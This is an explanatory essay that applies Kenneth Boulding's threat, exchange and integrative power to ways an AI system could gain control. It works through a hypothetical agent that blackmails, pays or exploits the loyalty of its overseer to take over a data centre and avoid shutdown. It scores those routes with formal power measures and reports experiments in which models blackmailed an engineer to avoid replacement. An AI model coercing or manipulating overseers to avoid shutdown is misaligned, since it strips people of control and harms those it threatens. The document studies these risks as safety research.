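# Threat, exchange and loyalty: Boulding's three kinds of power as routes by which an AI could gain control

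## Boulding's three kinds of power

The economist Kenneth Boulding (1910–1993) distinguished threat power, exchange power and integrative power as three ways in which one party can get another to act. He developed the distinction over almost three decades, from *Conflict and Defense* in 1962 to *Three Faces of Power* in 1989. Threat power works through the promise of harm to a person who refuses, exchange power through an offer that the person wants and is free to turn down, and integrative power through loyalty, respect, shared identity, legitimacy or love. Boulding had people, firms and governments in mind, but researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can extend his distinction to classify the ways an AI system could come to control what people do.

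Boulding grew up in a working-class family in Liverpool and won a scholarship to Oxford in chemistry, which he soon gave up for economics. According to HET Website's *Kenneth E. Boulding, 1910-1993*, he joined the Quakers in his first year there, and his pacifism guided him for the rest of his life. In 1942 he lost his post with the League of Nations at Princeton over a pacifist tract. He won the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's prize for economists under forty, in 1949 and became the association's president in 1968. He also helped to found peace research, the study of how wars start and how people can avoid them, and co-founded the field's *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1957. In *Kenneth Boulding*, Alshamy and Coyne (2023) credit him with three dozen books and at least eight hundred articles, but still call him underappreciated. They cite the economist Robert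 Heilbroner's 1975 explanation that readers did not know what to do with insights as abstract as Boulding's.

### The three sentences

Boulding's *Three Faces of Power* loosely defines power as "the ability to get what we want" (p. 17). The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch observes in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding’s Three Faces of Power* (2017) that this covers a lot, because what people want depends on preferences that something must have shaped, and social norms keep people from doing many things they easily could. The definition even includes power over a tree or a lump of clay. Boulding narrows it to power over people by imagining three sentences that one party, A, might say to another, B. Alshamy and Coyne give these sentences with their page numbers.

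Boulding sums up threat on page 25: "You do something I want, or I will do something you do not want". A bandit who demands money at gunpoint is the textbook case, but most threats are more ordinary. Boulding's earlier article *Perspectives on Violence* (1983) lists the driver who pulls over when a police car flashes its lights, and the student who writes a term paper because she will otherwise get no grade.

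In exchange, A tells B, "You do something I want and I will do something you want" (page 27). Buying a loaf of bread is an everyday example, though the buyer and seller usually don't discuss terms.

The sentence for integrative power, on page 29, is "You do something for me because you love me". For example, a woman drives her brother to the airport at five in the morning because he is her brother. Love is the strongest of the possible motives, but Alshamy and Coyne note that respect, pride, guilt or shame can take its place. Integrative power therefore also covers an employee who stays late for a manager she admires and a son who visits his parents mainly because he would feel bad if he stayed away.

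In both threat and exchange, A makes what happens to B depend on what B does, but Boulding distinguishes the two. When a bandit spares a victim's life in return for a wallet, Boulding considers the apparent trade a fraud. The victim hands over a good, while the bandit only refrains from doing harm, which Boulding says is very different from doing good. In an exchange, each side has a veto, so it goes ahead only if both expect, at least at the time, to be better off.

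Suppose a man is walking down the street with $100. A shopkeeper offers him a coat for it, and if he refuses, he keeps his $100. Further along, a robber demands the same $100. If the man refuses, he may be shot, and if he agrees, he is left with nothing. Because the amount is the same both times, telling exchange from threat requires a baseline, which is how he would have fared had he met neither of them. Refusing the shopkeeper leaves him at the baseline, while the robber puts him below it whatever he answers.

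The test is harder to apply when A helped create B's starting position. A company that sells water in a drought is making an offer, but if it drained the wells, its customers have good reason to regard the same terms as a threat. Boulding accepts that real exchanges may contain deceit and some coercion but calls these secondary aspects of the process, which dismisses them too quickly in cases like this one.

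The sentence about love has "because" where the others have "or" and "and", so it sets no condition. A neither threatens B nor offers B anything, and B acts on a motive B already has.

### Two lists that readers run together

Boulding used more than one set of names for his three kinds of power. Lloyd, in *Boulding's Global-Socialist Theory of Philanthropy*, quotes him listing "threat power, economic power, and integrative power" on page 10 of the 1989 book and "destructive power, productive power, and integrative power" on page 25. Gleditsch finds the terminology "less clean" than the title suggests and distinguishes a list of consequences from a list of behaviours. In the first list, destructive power removes things that people value, productive power creates them, and integrative power fosters solidarity, which affects how well a group can act together. The second list consists of threat,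 exchange and love. Gleditsch judges that the two lists map onto each other only imperfectly.

Commentators tend to use only one of the lists or to merge the two. Irénées' *Integrative Power* (2013), an entry on a French website of peace resources, gives the three faces as destructive, productive and integrative. Alshamy and Coyne merge the lists in phrases such as "the destructive power of threat systems". In many cases this does no harm, because threats often end in destruction and trade often makes people richer. But Boulding's own examples show how easily the two lists can diverge.

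Boulding classes taxation as a threat, since most people pay because the state will punish them if they do not, but its consequences can be good. He adds that without such threats there would be no government and no public goods, such as roads and schools. The cigarette trade is exchange, since smokers buy freely, but it causes cancers, which Boulding counts among the industry's unintended "bads". Love can also serve destruction. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who founded a society for systems research with Boulding in the 1950s, observes that some of the strongest attachments between people arise among soldiers facing death together. He adds in *Threat, Trade, and Love* that this loyalty to comrades, which makes an army fight better, outlasts any belief in the cause.

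A successful threat also destroys nothing. If a robber's victim hands over the wallet, the robber doesn't fire. An observer who looked only for damage would miss every threat that worked. The list of behaviours is therefore the one to use for explaining an agent's route to control, meaning how it came to have control, as distinct from how much it ends up with.

### The social triangle

*The World as a Total System* (Boulding, 1985) describes a "social triangle" whose corners represent 100 percent threat, 100 percent exchange and 100 percent integration. Every real institution combines these kinds of power and so lies somewhere inside the triangle. Because the three shares must add up to 100 percent, any two determine the third, and a flat figure can show every combination. An institution that was 70 percent threat, 20 percent integration and 10 percent exchange would be a point near the threat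 corner, slightly closer to the integration corner than to the exchange corner. These percentages are only an illustration; Boulding placed institutions by judgement.

Boulding put the armed forces near the threat corner, together with the police, bandits and taxes. An army exists to threaten, and it also threatens deserters. But it pays its soldiers, which is exchange. Gleditsch stresses that armies are ultimately effective because they can make people fight as teams. An army with weapons but no cohesion tends to fall apart in combat.

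A bank belongs near the exchange corner, with corporations, stock markets and auctions, because depositors and borrowers use it when the terms suit them. Some threat is also present, as Alshamy and Coyne say of property relations in general, because courts can seize a defaulter's house. A bank also relies on integrative power, since depositors have to trust it, and it can fail within days if it loses their trust.

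Families lie near the integrative corner, along with monasteries, communes and churches. Even so, Boulding finds exchange in the family, as in nearly all human relationships. People keep some sense of what they give and receive, and grow dissatisfied when the two differ greatly. Threat is present too. In the 1983 article he writes about battered women and children, and about the household that "shuts its front door on the world", so that nobody outside learns what goes on.

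*Stabilizing American Society* (Fontaine, 2010) presents the triangle as the culmination of Boulding's long campaign to unite the social sciences. In Fontaine's account, Boulding attributed the troubles of American society to an unbalanced mixture of the three kinds of power, and hoped that social scientists could help policy makers find a better balance. The economist Raul Caruso still treats the triangle as a foundation of his own field, peace economics. *The Foundation of Peace Economics in the Thought of Kenneth Boulding* (Caruso, 2024) traces to Boulding the field's idea that peace differs from deterrence. Two countries that hold back only because each fears the other are still in a threat system, whereas in a stable peace integrative relations outweigh both threat and trade.

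### Why threat and exchange need legitimacy

Boulding treated legitimacy as an especially important part of integrative power. He meant by it the widespread acceptance of a government, practice or organisation as rightful. In *The World as a Total System*, he doubts that anyone should look for a single process on which the rest of society depends, but writes that legitimacy would be a good candidate, because a person or organisation that loses it, in their own eyes or in the eyes of others, finds it almost impossible to carry on.

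A threat that has to work only once, such as a bandit's, needs no acceptance because the bandit is gone before anyone can object. A tax collector, however, comes back every year. According to the 1983 article, a threat can persist only if the people under it grant the threatener some legitimacy. Otherwise they look for ways to avoid paying, since a threatened person can also defy, flee or threaten back. The bandit's victims may band together and hunt him down, or set up a police force. Alshamy and Coyne argue that a ruler whom nobody loves or respects has to spend more and more on organising threats, until the expense becomes prohibitive, and they cite the history of revolutions as evidence. They also interpret the renaming of war departments as departments of defence as an attempt to win acceptance for a threat.

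The threatener's own side must also believe in its legitimacy. Boulding calls terrorists "soldiers without a government". Most outsiders regard them as illegitimate, but they could not go on without believing in their own legitimacy. He interprets the hunger strikes of Irish Republican Army prisoners as an attempt to be treated as enemies, who have some legitimacy, rather than as criminals, who have none.

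Exchange depends on legitimacy because it depends on property. People can sell only what others accept as theirs, and ownership always carries an implicit threat against anyone who takes the thing without paying. When people stop accepting the ownership, the trade stops too. Boulding's example is slavery, which became illegitimate when people no longer regarded human beings as rightful objects of property and exchange.

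The same example exposes a weakness in the argument. The slave trade went on for centuries without enslaved people having to think their bondage rightful. Rapoport describes a similar case in Sparta, where a small elite had to turn its whole society into a military camp to hold down the helots, a population of unfree labourers. He compares such societies to prisons, static until they collapse all at once. Rule by threat can evidently last a long time without the consent of the threatened, provided the people making the threats accept one another's authority and are willing to pay for guards. Boulding's claim therefore holds only in a weaker form than his wording suggests. Legitimacy reduces the effort and resources that threat and exchange require, and the people whose acceptance matters are those who could otherwise bring the arrangement down.

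### Why Boulding ranked integrative power highest

Boulding calls integrative power "the most dominant and significant form of power" (1989, p. 10, quoted by Lloyd). He nicknamed the three kinds the stick, the carrot and the hug, and writes that all of them may be necessary but that "the greatest of these is the hug" (p. 250).

This ranking rests partly on the dependence just described. If threats and trade both depend on legitimacy, and legitimacy is a form of integrative power, then both depend on integrative power. Integrative power depends less on them. Gleditsch mentions the Pope, who has influence without an army. In Gleditsch's summary of Boulding's view, military power achieves little where there is almost no integrative capacity, while a group with enough integrative power can matter with hardly any weapons.

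Boulding also argued that people overrate threats. Alshamy and Coyne find this theme throughout his work, and it is sharpest in his writing on nuclear deterrence. A threat of nuclear war deters only if there is some chance that someone will carry it out. In 1988 Boulding suggested that this chance might be 1 percent a year, though he said the figure was only a guess. At that rate, deterrence has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred years (0.99^100) and a 63 percent chance of breaking down. Over four hundred years, the chance of a breakdown rises to 98 percent. A different guess would change only how long a breakdown is likely to take. The argument does require that the yearly chance never shrinks towards zero. If it fell fast enough because the two sides came to trust each other, the peace might last indefinitely, but it would then depend in large part on trust, which is close to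 what Boulding wanted to show.

Lloyd sees a problem with the ranking because Boulding's writing makes it hard to separate what is the case from what ought to be. "Greatest" may mean most effective, or it may mean best. Boulding, a Quaker, plainly believed both, but a reader can accept the claim about effectiveness without the other. Loyalty moves people whether or not its object deserves it. Rapoport saw the danger in this, because a person who counts the members of his group as part of himself has drawn a line that leaves other people outside, and large groups bound this way can do each other far more damage than individuals could.

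### Two criticisms

Gleditsch admires the book and says it shaped his own research, which gives his criticism more weight. He says Boulding chose his many examples selectively and paid little attention to systematic evidence or to how the different kinds of power might be measured. Examples chosen this way can show that each kind of power exists, but not how common it is or whether integrative power really outweighs threat across a fair sample of cases. Boulding admitted part of this himself when he called integrative power "very hard to quantify" (p. 109, quoted by Lloyd).

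One answer is that the distinction has proved useful to people who do collect systematic evidence. As a student, Gleditsch had learned from the literature on nonviolent resistance that rulers fall when people stop complying, and from economics why people so seldom act together even when they share an interest. He had not learned from either what does bring them to act. Boulding's categories gave him an idea of where to look, and he went on to study ethnic mobilisation in civil wars and the spread of democracy. He uses them to analyse the revolutions in Eastern Europe, where shared national identity brought people into the streets (integrative power) and opportunistic members of the old elite changed sides once they thought socialist rule was finished, many of them later regaining political influence (exchange). He also finds it remarkable that Boulding, writing mostly during the Cold War,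 held that historians had overestimated the impact of war, shortly before the Cold War ended without any clear change in military strength. Boulding's success here is impressive, but it is again a single, selected example.

Boulding's 1983 article suggests one way to measure threat. He says the threat in his income tax is roughly the difference between what he pays and what he would give if the government lived on donations, like a charity. If someone pays $10,000 but would have given $1,500, the threat accounts for the other $8,500. Nobody can directly observe what a person would have given, but a survey or an experiment could estimate it. The same method applies to other cases, by comparing how far a person complies under a threat with what they would do without it.

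Rapoport's more fundamental objection is that Boulding's terms have no operational definitions. Boulding gives no procedure that two observers could use to check whether a relationship is one of threat, trade or love. Rapoport concludes that the scheme can't be rigorously tested and is neither true nor false in the scientific sense. He compares it to Heraclitus's remark about the river and Clausewitz's about war.

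Rapoport then answers much of this himself. Images of this kind have a different use, fixing attention on what matters most, and he thinks Boulding's do that for relations between people and between nations. He also begins to supply the missing definitions. Trade is easy to tie to observable things. Cold War strategic theorists had already made threats calculable, as a loss multiplied by the probability of suffering it. For love, Rapoport proposes "extension of self", meaning that a person loves another to the extent that they count the other's gains and losses when evaluating an outcome for themselves.

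Rapoport gives no formula, but the idea can be expressed by setting B's satisfaction equal to B's own gain plus *w* times A's gain, where *w* is the weight B gives to A. Suppose a favour takes B 3 units of effort and is worth 10 to A. B will do it unasked and unpaid if 10 × *w* is greater than 3, or *w* is above 0.3. At *w* = 1, B treats A's interests as his own. At *w* = 0 he is selfish, and below zero he enjoys A's losses. Boulding had described the same scale in 1983, with selfishness as the zero point between benevolence and malevolence, and he thought true selfishness was rather rare.

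This definition meets the objection for love and loyalty but does less well with legitimacy. A man who accepts a court's authority pays his fine because he thinks the court has a right to his obedience, not because he cares about the court's happiness. Someone who obeys out of shame need not care about the other person's welfare either. An observer would need another test for these cases, such as whether people still comply when nobody is watching and nothing is on offer. Integrative power, to which Boulding gave the most weight, therefore remains the least exact of the three notions.

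### The question for an AI system

None of the three sentences requires A to be human or to feel anything. Boulding points out that a threat need not come from malevolence, since the bandit may simply be selfish and the tax office is not supposed to bear the taxpayer any ill will. Rapoport writes that in a well-run system of exchange, it hardly matters who the other party is, only what each side wants and offers in return. The sentence about love mentions only B's love, and people have given years of their lives to flags, football clubs and dead founders that could not love them back.

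To threaten people, an AI system would have to be able to do harm, or at least make people believe that it could. To trade, it would need something people want and a way to deliver it. To have integrative power, it would need people to trust it, admire it, feel attached to it or accept its decisions as rightful. Each of these could give it some control, meaning the ability to decide what happens in a domain, including what people do there.

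## A worked case: three routes to control that receive the same score

An AI system that gained control through blackmail would leave people in a very different position from one that gained control because people were fond of it. But two well-known formal measures of an agent's power give both systems the same score if they can do the same things once in control. A case small enough to work out by hand shows why.

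### The overseer and the data centre

Suppose an AI agent wants control of a data centre, and the woman who oversees the agent decides whether to grant it. The agent can approach her once. It can threaten to publish her private messages, offer her money, or appeal to the loyalty she feels after working with it for years. If she yields, the agent can commit the machines permanently to one of four uses: forecasting the weather, designing drugs, proving theorems or mining cryptocurrency. If she refuses, she shuts the agent down for good.

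Researchers model situations like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A state describes how things stand at a given moment. The model of the data centre needs nine states: the starting point, a control state for each of the three routes, the four permanent uses, and shutdown. From a control state, the agent reaches whichever use it picks in one step. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If some part of the past still matters, the modeller has to include it in the description of the present state.

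The model represents a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number. An agent with that goal tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. For an agent that cares only about theorems, the theorem-proving state might have a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ (gamma) of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its full value, and a reward two steps away for 81 percent.

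### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view that some philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with so many things, while a person in handcuffs has very little. They turn the idea into a number, which they write in capitals as POWER. It expresses how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have:

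POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn at random. V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. E is the average over all the reward functions that could be drawn. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

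Suppose γ is 0.9, the control state has a reward of 0.3, and the four uses have rewards of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent does best by moving to the second use and staying there. A reward of 0.9 on every step forever is worth 9, or 8.1 if it starts one step from now. Adding the initial 0.3 makes V 8.4. Subtracting that 0.3 again and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9, the highest of the four rewards. The result is the same at any discount rate.

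The POWER of a control state is therefore the average value of the best of four rewards. If each reward is drawn independently from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, the chance that all four fall below some number x is x⁴, and the average of the highest is 1 − 1/5, or 4/5. For n permanent options, the average is n/(n + 1). Shutdown offers only one option, staying shut down, so its POWER is 1/2. This is above zero because some goals are satisfied fairly well by whatever happens once the agent is off.

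### Empowerment

The second measure comes from information theory and is older. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes from them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard introduction. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to somebody who sees only the state that results. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could get across in this way:

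empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about which state will result, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's action. In a control state, H(S | A) is zero because each action has exactly one result. H(S) is largest when the agent chooses the four uses equally often, at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Salge and colleagues show that in any world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. After shutdown the agent can reach only one state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits, and they treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

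This calculation doesn't involve goals. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than actual reward. Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure, partly because empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look. In one of their examples, the value alternates between two levels depending on whether that number is odd or even. The number of steps makes no difference to a control state in the data centre, because all four uses are permanent.

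Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also bases a safety method on this kind of quantity. The method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. If those tasks were the four uses of the data centre, winning control would change the agent's abilities by the same amount whether it used a threat or an appeal to loyalty, so the penalty for succeeding would also be the same.

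### The scores

The overseer may refuse, so the agent has to weigh the control state against shutdown. Suppose she gives in to the threat 60 percent of the time, responds to the appeal to loyalty equally often, and accepts the money 90 percent of the time. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the average POWER of the states they lead to. This is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68, for both the threat and the appeal to loyalty, and 0.77 for payment.

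The payment may use up something the agent needs. If the agent would otherwise have spent the money on equipment for mining cryptocurrency, it ends up with three uses to choose from instead of four. The POWER of that control state is then 3/4, and the average for the action falls to 0.725.

| Route | Chance that she yields | POWER if she yields | Average POWER | Average empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
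| Threat | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.20 bits |
| Payment | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.80 bits |
| Payment that costs one use | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 1.43 bits |
| Appeal to loyalty | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.20 bits |

Payment scores highest in the table only because the overseer accepts it more often. If a more frightening threat succeeded at a rate of 0.9, it would also score 0.77, and the agent would have all four uses left. Blackmail would then score higher than a costly payment. The scores depend only on how often a route works and how many options it leaves, so they don't distinguish an overseer who acts out of fear from one who acts out of affection.

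### Why the scores coincide

Both formulas depend only on what can happen after a given state, and neither contains a term for how the agent reached it. Once the agent is in control, it has the same four uses to choose from whichever route it took. A bank balance is similarly the same whether the account holder earned the money or stole it. The route would affect the score only if it changed what could happen later, as a theft might if the police were on their way.

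The model also represents the overseer only by three numbers, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, which are transition probabilities just as the chance that a door is unlocked would be. Telling a threat from an offer requires knowing how well off she would be if she refused. The agent's score doesn't include this, although somebody could compute a separate score for her.

Treating other people this way is normal when measuring a single agent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores a human who shares an environment with a robot, and its calculation averages the robot's action into the surroundings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) warns that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

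Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example of how odd the results can be. A group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them proposed something else, the rest would go along with it. Given how the others would behave, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney accepts this consequence of his definition, and it is harmless in this case. But if people deferred to an AI system in the same way, its score would be the same whether they did so out of terror, habit or devotion.

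Finally, the random goals ignore what the states mean to anyone. Each state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, so swapping the labels on weather forecasting and cryptocurrency mining changes nothing. Empowerment's inventors wanted this generality so that the measure would apply to any agent in any environment. Salge and colleagues repeat three of Klyubin and colleagues' examples: money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees, and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. Money is a means of exchange and status is close to what Boulding called integrative power, but the formula treats both the same way as sugar. Although this generality is useful for comparing a robot with a bacterium, it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how an agent is treating people.

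### Would a fuller description of the state help?

The obvious remedy is to record in every state whether the overseer resents or trusts the agent. Each state would then contain the relevant information about the past, as the Markov assumption requires.

Labelling outcomes by the overseer's attitude does not by itself change the scores. Suppose the modeller splits each of the four uses in two, so that weather forecasting, for example, has one version with a resentful overseer and one with a trusting overseer. The agent can reach the four resentful versions after a threat and the four trusting versions after an appeal to loyalty. The best of four random rewards still averages 4/5 in both cases.

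The scores differ once resentment has consequences. If a resentful overseer has a one in five chance of sabotaging the agent and shutting it down just as it makes its choice, the POWER of the control state after a threat falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and the average for threatening her falls from 0.68 to 0.644. Loyalty stays at 0.68, so it now scores higher than the threat. Including this risk improves the model, because threats often make enemies and a modeller who left them out would overrate threats. But a power supply that failed one time in five would lower the score by the same amount. The agent could also bring the threat's score back to 0.68 by locking the overseer out of the building, which would make her situation worse.

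Another option is to change the goals over which the measure averages. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is so sensitive to this choice that even the shutdown state gets the highest possible score if the only goal considered is to be in that state. A modeller could subtract 0.3 from the reward of every outcome with a resentful overseer. The control state after a threat would then have a POWER of 0.5, no better than shutdown. The routes would now get different scores, but only because the modeller decided beforehand how bad resentment was.

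More detail can also distort the scores. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. From outside, this would look much like shutdown. But if the overseer's refusal sent the agent into a Dreamland of nine states, and the agent could stay in any of them, refusal would have a POWER of 9/10, which is higher than that of control. The average would rise to 0.84 for the threat but only to 0.81 for payment, so the less reliable route would score higher because it fails more often.

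Describing the overseer's feelings can distort the score in the same way. If the modeller distinguished ten shades of trust but only one of resentment, and the agent could move the overseer from one shade to another, the loyal route would score higher just because the model had more categories for trust. A more detailed description of states is still useful, since no measure can use information that the model leaves out. But someone also has to decide which differences between states matter, because counting the states can't determine that.

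### Power to do things and power over people

Bales distinguishes two notions of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over is the ability to get another person to do things they would not otherwise do. The scores in the table, POWER and empowerment, measure versions of power-to, while the threat, exchange and loyalty in Boulding's three sentences are ways of having power over someone. In the data centre, the agent uses its power over the overseer to acquire the power to run the machines.

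A person can gain power-to without taking anything from anyone else. Bales gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer and grows rich from it. She can now do more than before, and so can her patients. Power-over isn't always objectionable either. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach from an earlier writer, Allen. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent to this and benefit from it, so it would be wrong to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over people.

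This matters for arguments about AI because the usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, energy or computers, but that doesn't directly imply that people will lose out. Bales fills this gap in the argument by giving two reasons why a system that wanted power-to might also want power over people. Their work could be useful to it, and they might otherwise switch it off or build a rival. Both reasons apply to the overseer, who controls access to the data centre and can switch the system off.

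He then compares force with trade. Countries use both war and trade to get what other countries produce, and trade is often cheaper even for the stronger side. An AI system that used force would invite people to retaliate, perhaps with AI systems of their own, whereas trade would give them a reason to leave it running. His argument also assumes that the system is moderately capable, because a weak one could not gain power over people and a very strong one might have little to gain from their work and little to fear from them.

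Whether the overseer has been dominated depends partly on the route. Bales mentions two tests. Under the stricter one, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit. Even the payment would fail this test, since the agent is pursuing its own ends. The other test requires only that the person benefits, so a fair payment would pass, while blackmail fails both tests. Loyalty is harder to classify, because a loyal overseer may gladly hand over the data centre and still be worse off. Bales discusses force and trade at some length but mentions social manipulation only briefly, and his paper has no counterpart to Boulding's third kind of power. His distinction therefore explains only part of what the formal scores leave out.

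Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### What the theorems about power-seeking establish

A POWER score does not by itself predict behaviour. Turner and colleagues connect the two by proving that states with more options have more POWER for most goals, and that in many environments most goals make it best to keep options open. By "most" they mean that, of all the ways to shuffle any goal's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller.

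In the data centre, an agent that cared only about where it ended up would prefer shutdown to control if shutdown had the highest of the five final rewards. If the rewards are drawn at random, this happens one time in five. In the other four cases, the agent should choose the route most likely to succeed, which is payment so long as payment costs it nothing. The theorems give the same kind of result for much larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

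Turner and colleagues conjecture from results like these that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that their mathematics does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The proofs cover agents that always choose perfectly, which real systems rarely do.

Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of what the case for catastrophe needs, which is that AI agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that power is useful does not show that an agent will seek it regardless of what else it values. He says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

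He also finds a gap in the step from avoiding shutdown to taking over. The theorems concern an agent's tendency to avoid being switched off. That tendency might explain why people would struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to think an agent would try. An agent might keep its options open for another purpose, such as saving the whales.

Thorstad's strongest point is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it was likely to have. Suppose he meets an old lady at a kerb and values helping her across at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling his values produces a man who values robbery at 1 and help at −100. It doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man, or that he is lucky not to be. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her would greatly increase the number of shuffles in which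 he prefers crime, without making him any more dangerous. Developers likewise don't assign goals to AI systems at random. They train them, imperfectly, towards goals they have chosen, so we learn little about which goals training is likely to produce by counting the conceivable ones.

Turner's later theorems address the complaint that real systems are not optimal. They drop the requirement of perfect choice and apply to any decision-making procedure that people can retarget, roughly one that they can point at different goals by changing its settings. He observes that useful methods of training AI can often be retargeted. The theorems are a weaker answer to Thorstad's example of the old lady, because a training method that could aim at many goals is not equally likely to aim at each.

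Tarsney, responding to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper, offers the best defence of the underlying idea. He treats an agent's options as the lotteries it can bring about, rather than counting states. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and is almost certain to choose it if the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction.

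His definition handles the data centre well if the example allows an agent in control to switch itself off at any time. Payment then makes possible everything that the threat does. The paying agent could match the threat's 60 percent chance of ending up with weather forecasting by going ahead in two thirds of the cases where the overseer accepted and switching itself off in the rest, since two thirds of 90 percent is 60 percent. The definition also handles Dreamland if an agent in control can choose to enter it, because control then offers everything that Dreamland does, regardless of how many sheep there are to count there.

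The drawback of this robustness is that many choices have no ranking. When paying means losing the cryptocurrency option, neither route includes the other. An agent that cared only about cryptocurrency would have a 60 percent chance of getting it by threat and none by payment, while an agent that wanted theorems would do better to pay. POWER still scores payment higher, at 0.725 to 0.68, but only because it averages over goals drawn in one particular way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict agents' choices when we know almost nothing about their goals. He expects his results to be most informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal, and much less informative in a crowded world where no agent can hope for such power.

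Tarsney's answer saves the claim that power is useful for most goals, but Thorstad's main objection still stands. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

Tarsney's definition also gives the threat and the appeal to loyalty the same score, because with equal success rates they make exactly the same lotteries available. An agent that cares only about final outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer either. It would have a reason if it cared about its own conduct, for example if it were averse to threatening people. Tarsney mentions such preferences but leaves them for later work. He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, and the same reasoning would apply to threats. Predicting which route a real system would take therefore requires evidence about how its developers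 trained it and how it behaves when a threat is available.

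## Threat: blackmail experiments and an attack on a software maintainer

Much of the evidence about how AI systems behave when they can make threats comes from a scenario that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public in May 2025. It appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing how the model behaved in tests. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the main points. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

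This matches the negative form of threat that Boulding describes in *The World as a Total System*, in which A promises to refrain from something B doesn't want if B refrains from something A doesn't want. The model would keep quiet about the affair as long as the engineer left it running.

### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model chooses by itself in pursuit of its goals. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company where the models could blackmail an executive. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates between 65 and 96 percent for leading models, while *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives the range as 79 to 96 percent. Opus 4 had the 96 percent rate.

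These rates count blackmail attempts. The executive was fictional, so nobody had to decide whether to give in, and the experiments don't show how often a threat would succeed. The agent's score in the data centre depended on that success rate.

According to Hryszko's summary, models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement had the same goals, although an agent that cared only about those goals would have no reason to object to being replaced. Instructions such as not to jeopardise human safety made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. Models also attempted it more often when the reasoning they wrote before acting treated the scenario as real rather than as a test. This suggests that tests may understate what models would do in real situations. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model's written reasoning may not reflect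 why it acts.

In a 2025 study that Hryszko describes, Gomez adapted the scenario for ten models and added an independently governed channel through which they could escalate concerns. With this channel, the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent. Gomez also found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used sensitive information to pressure people when neither their goals nor their autonomy was in danger.

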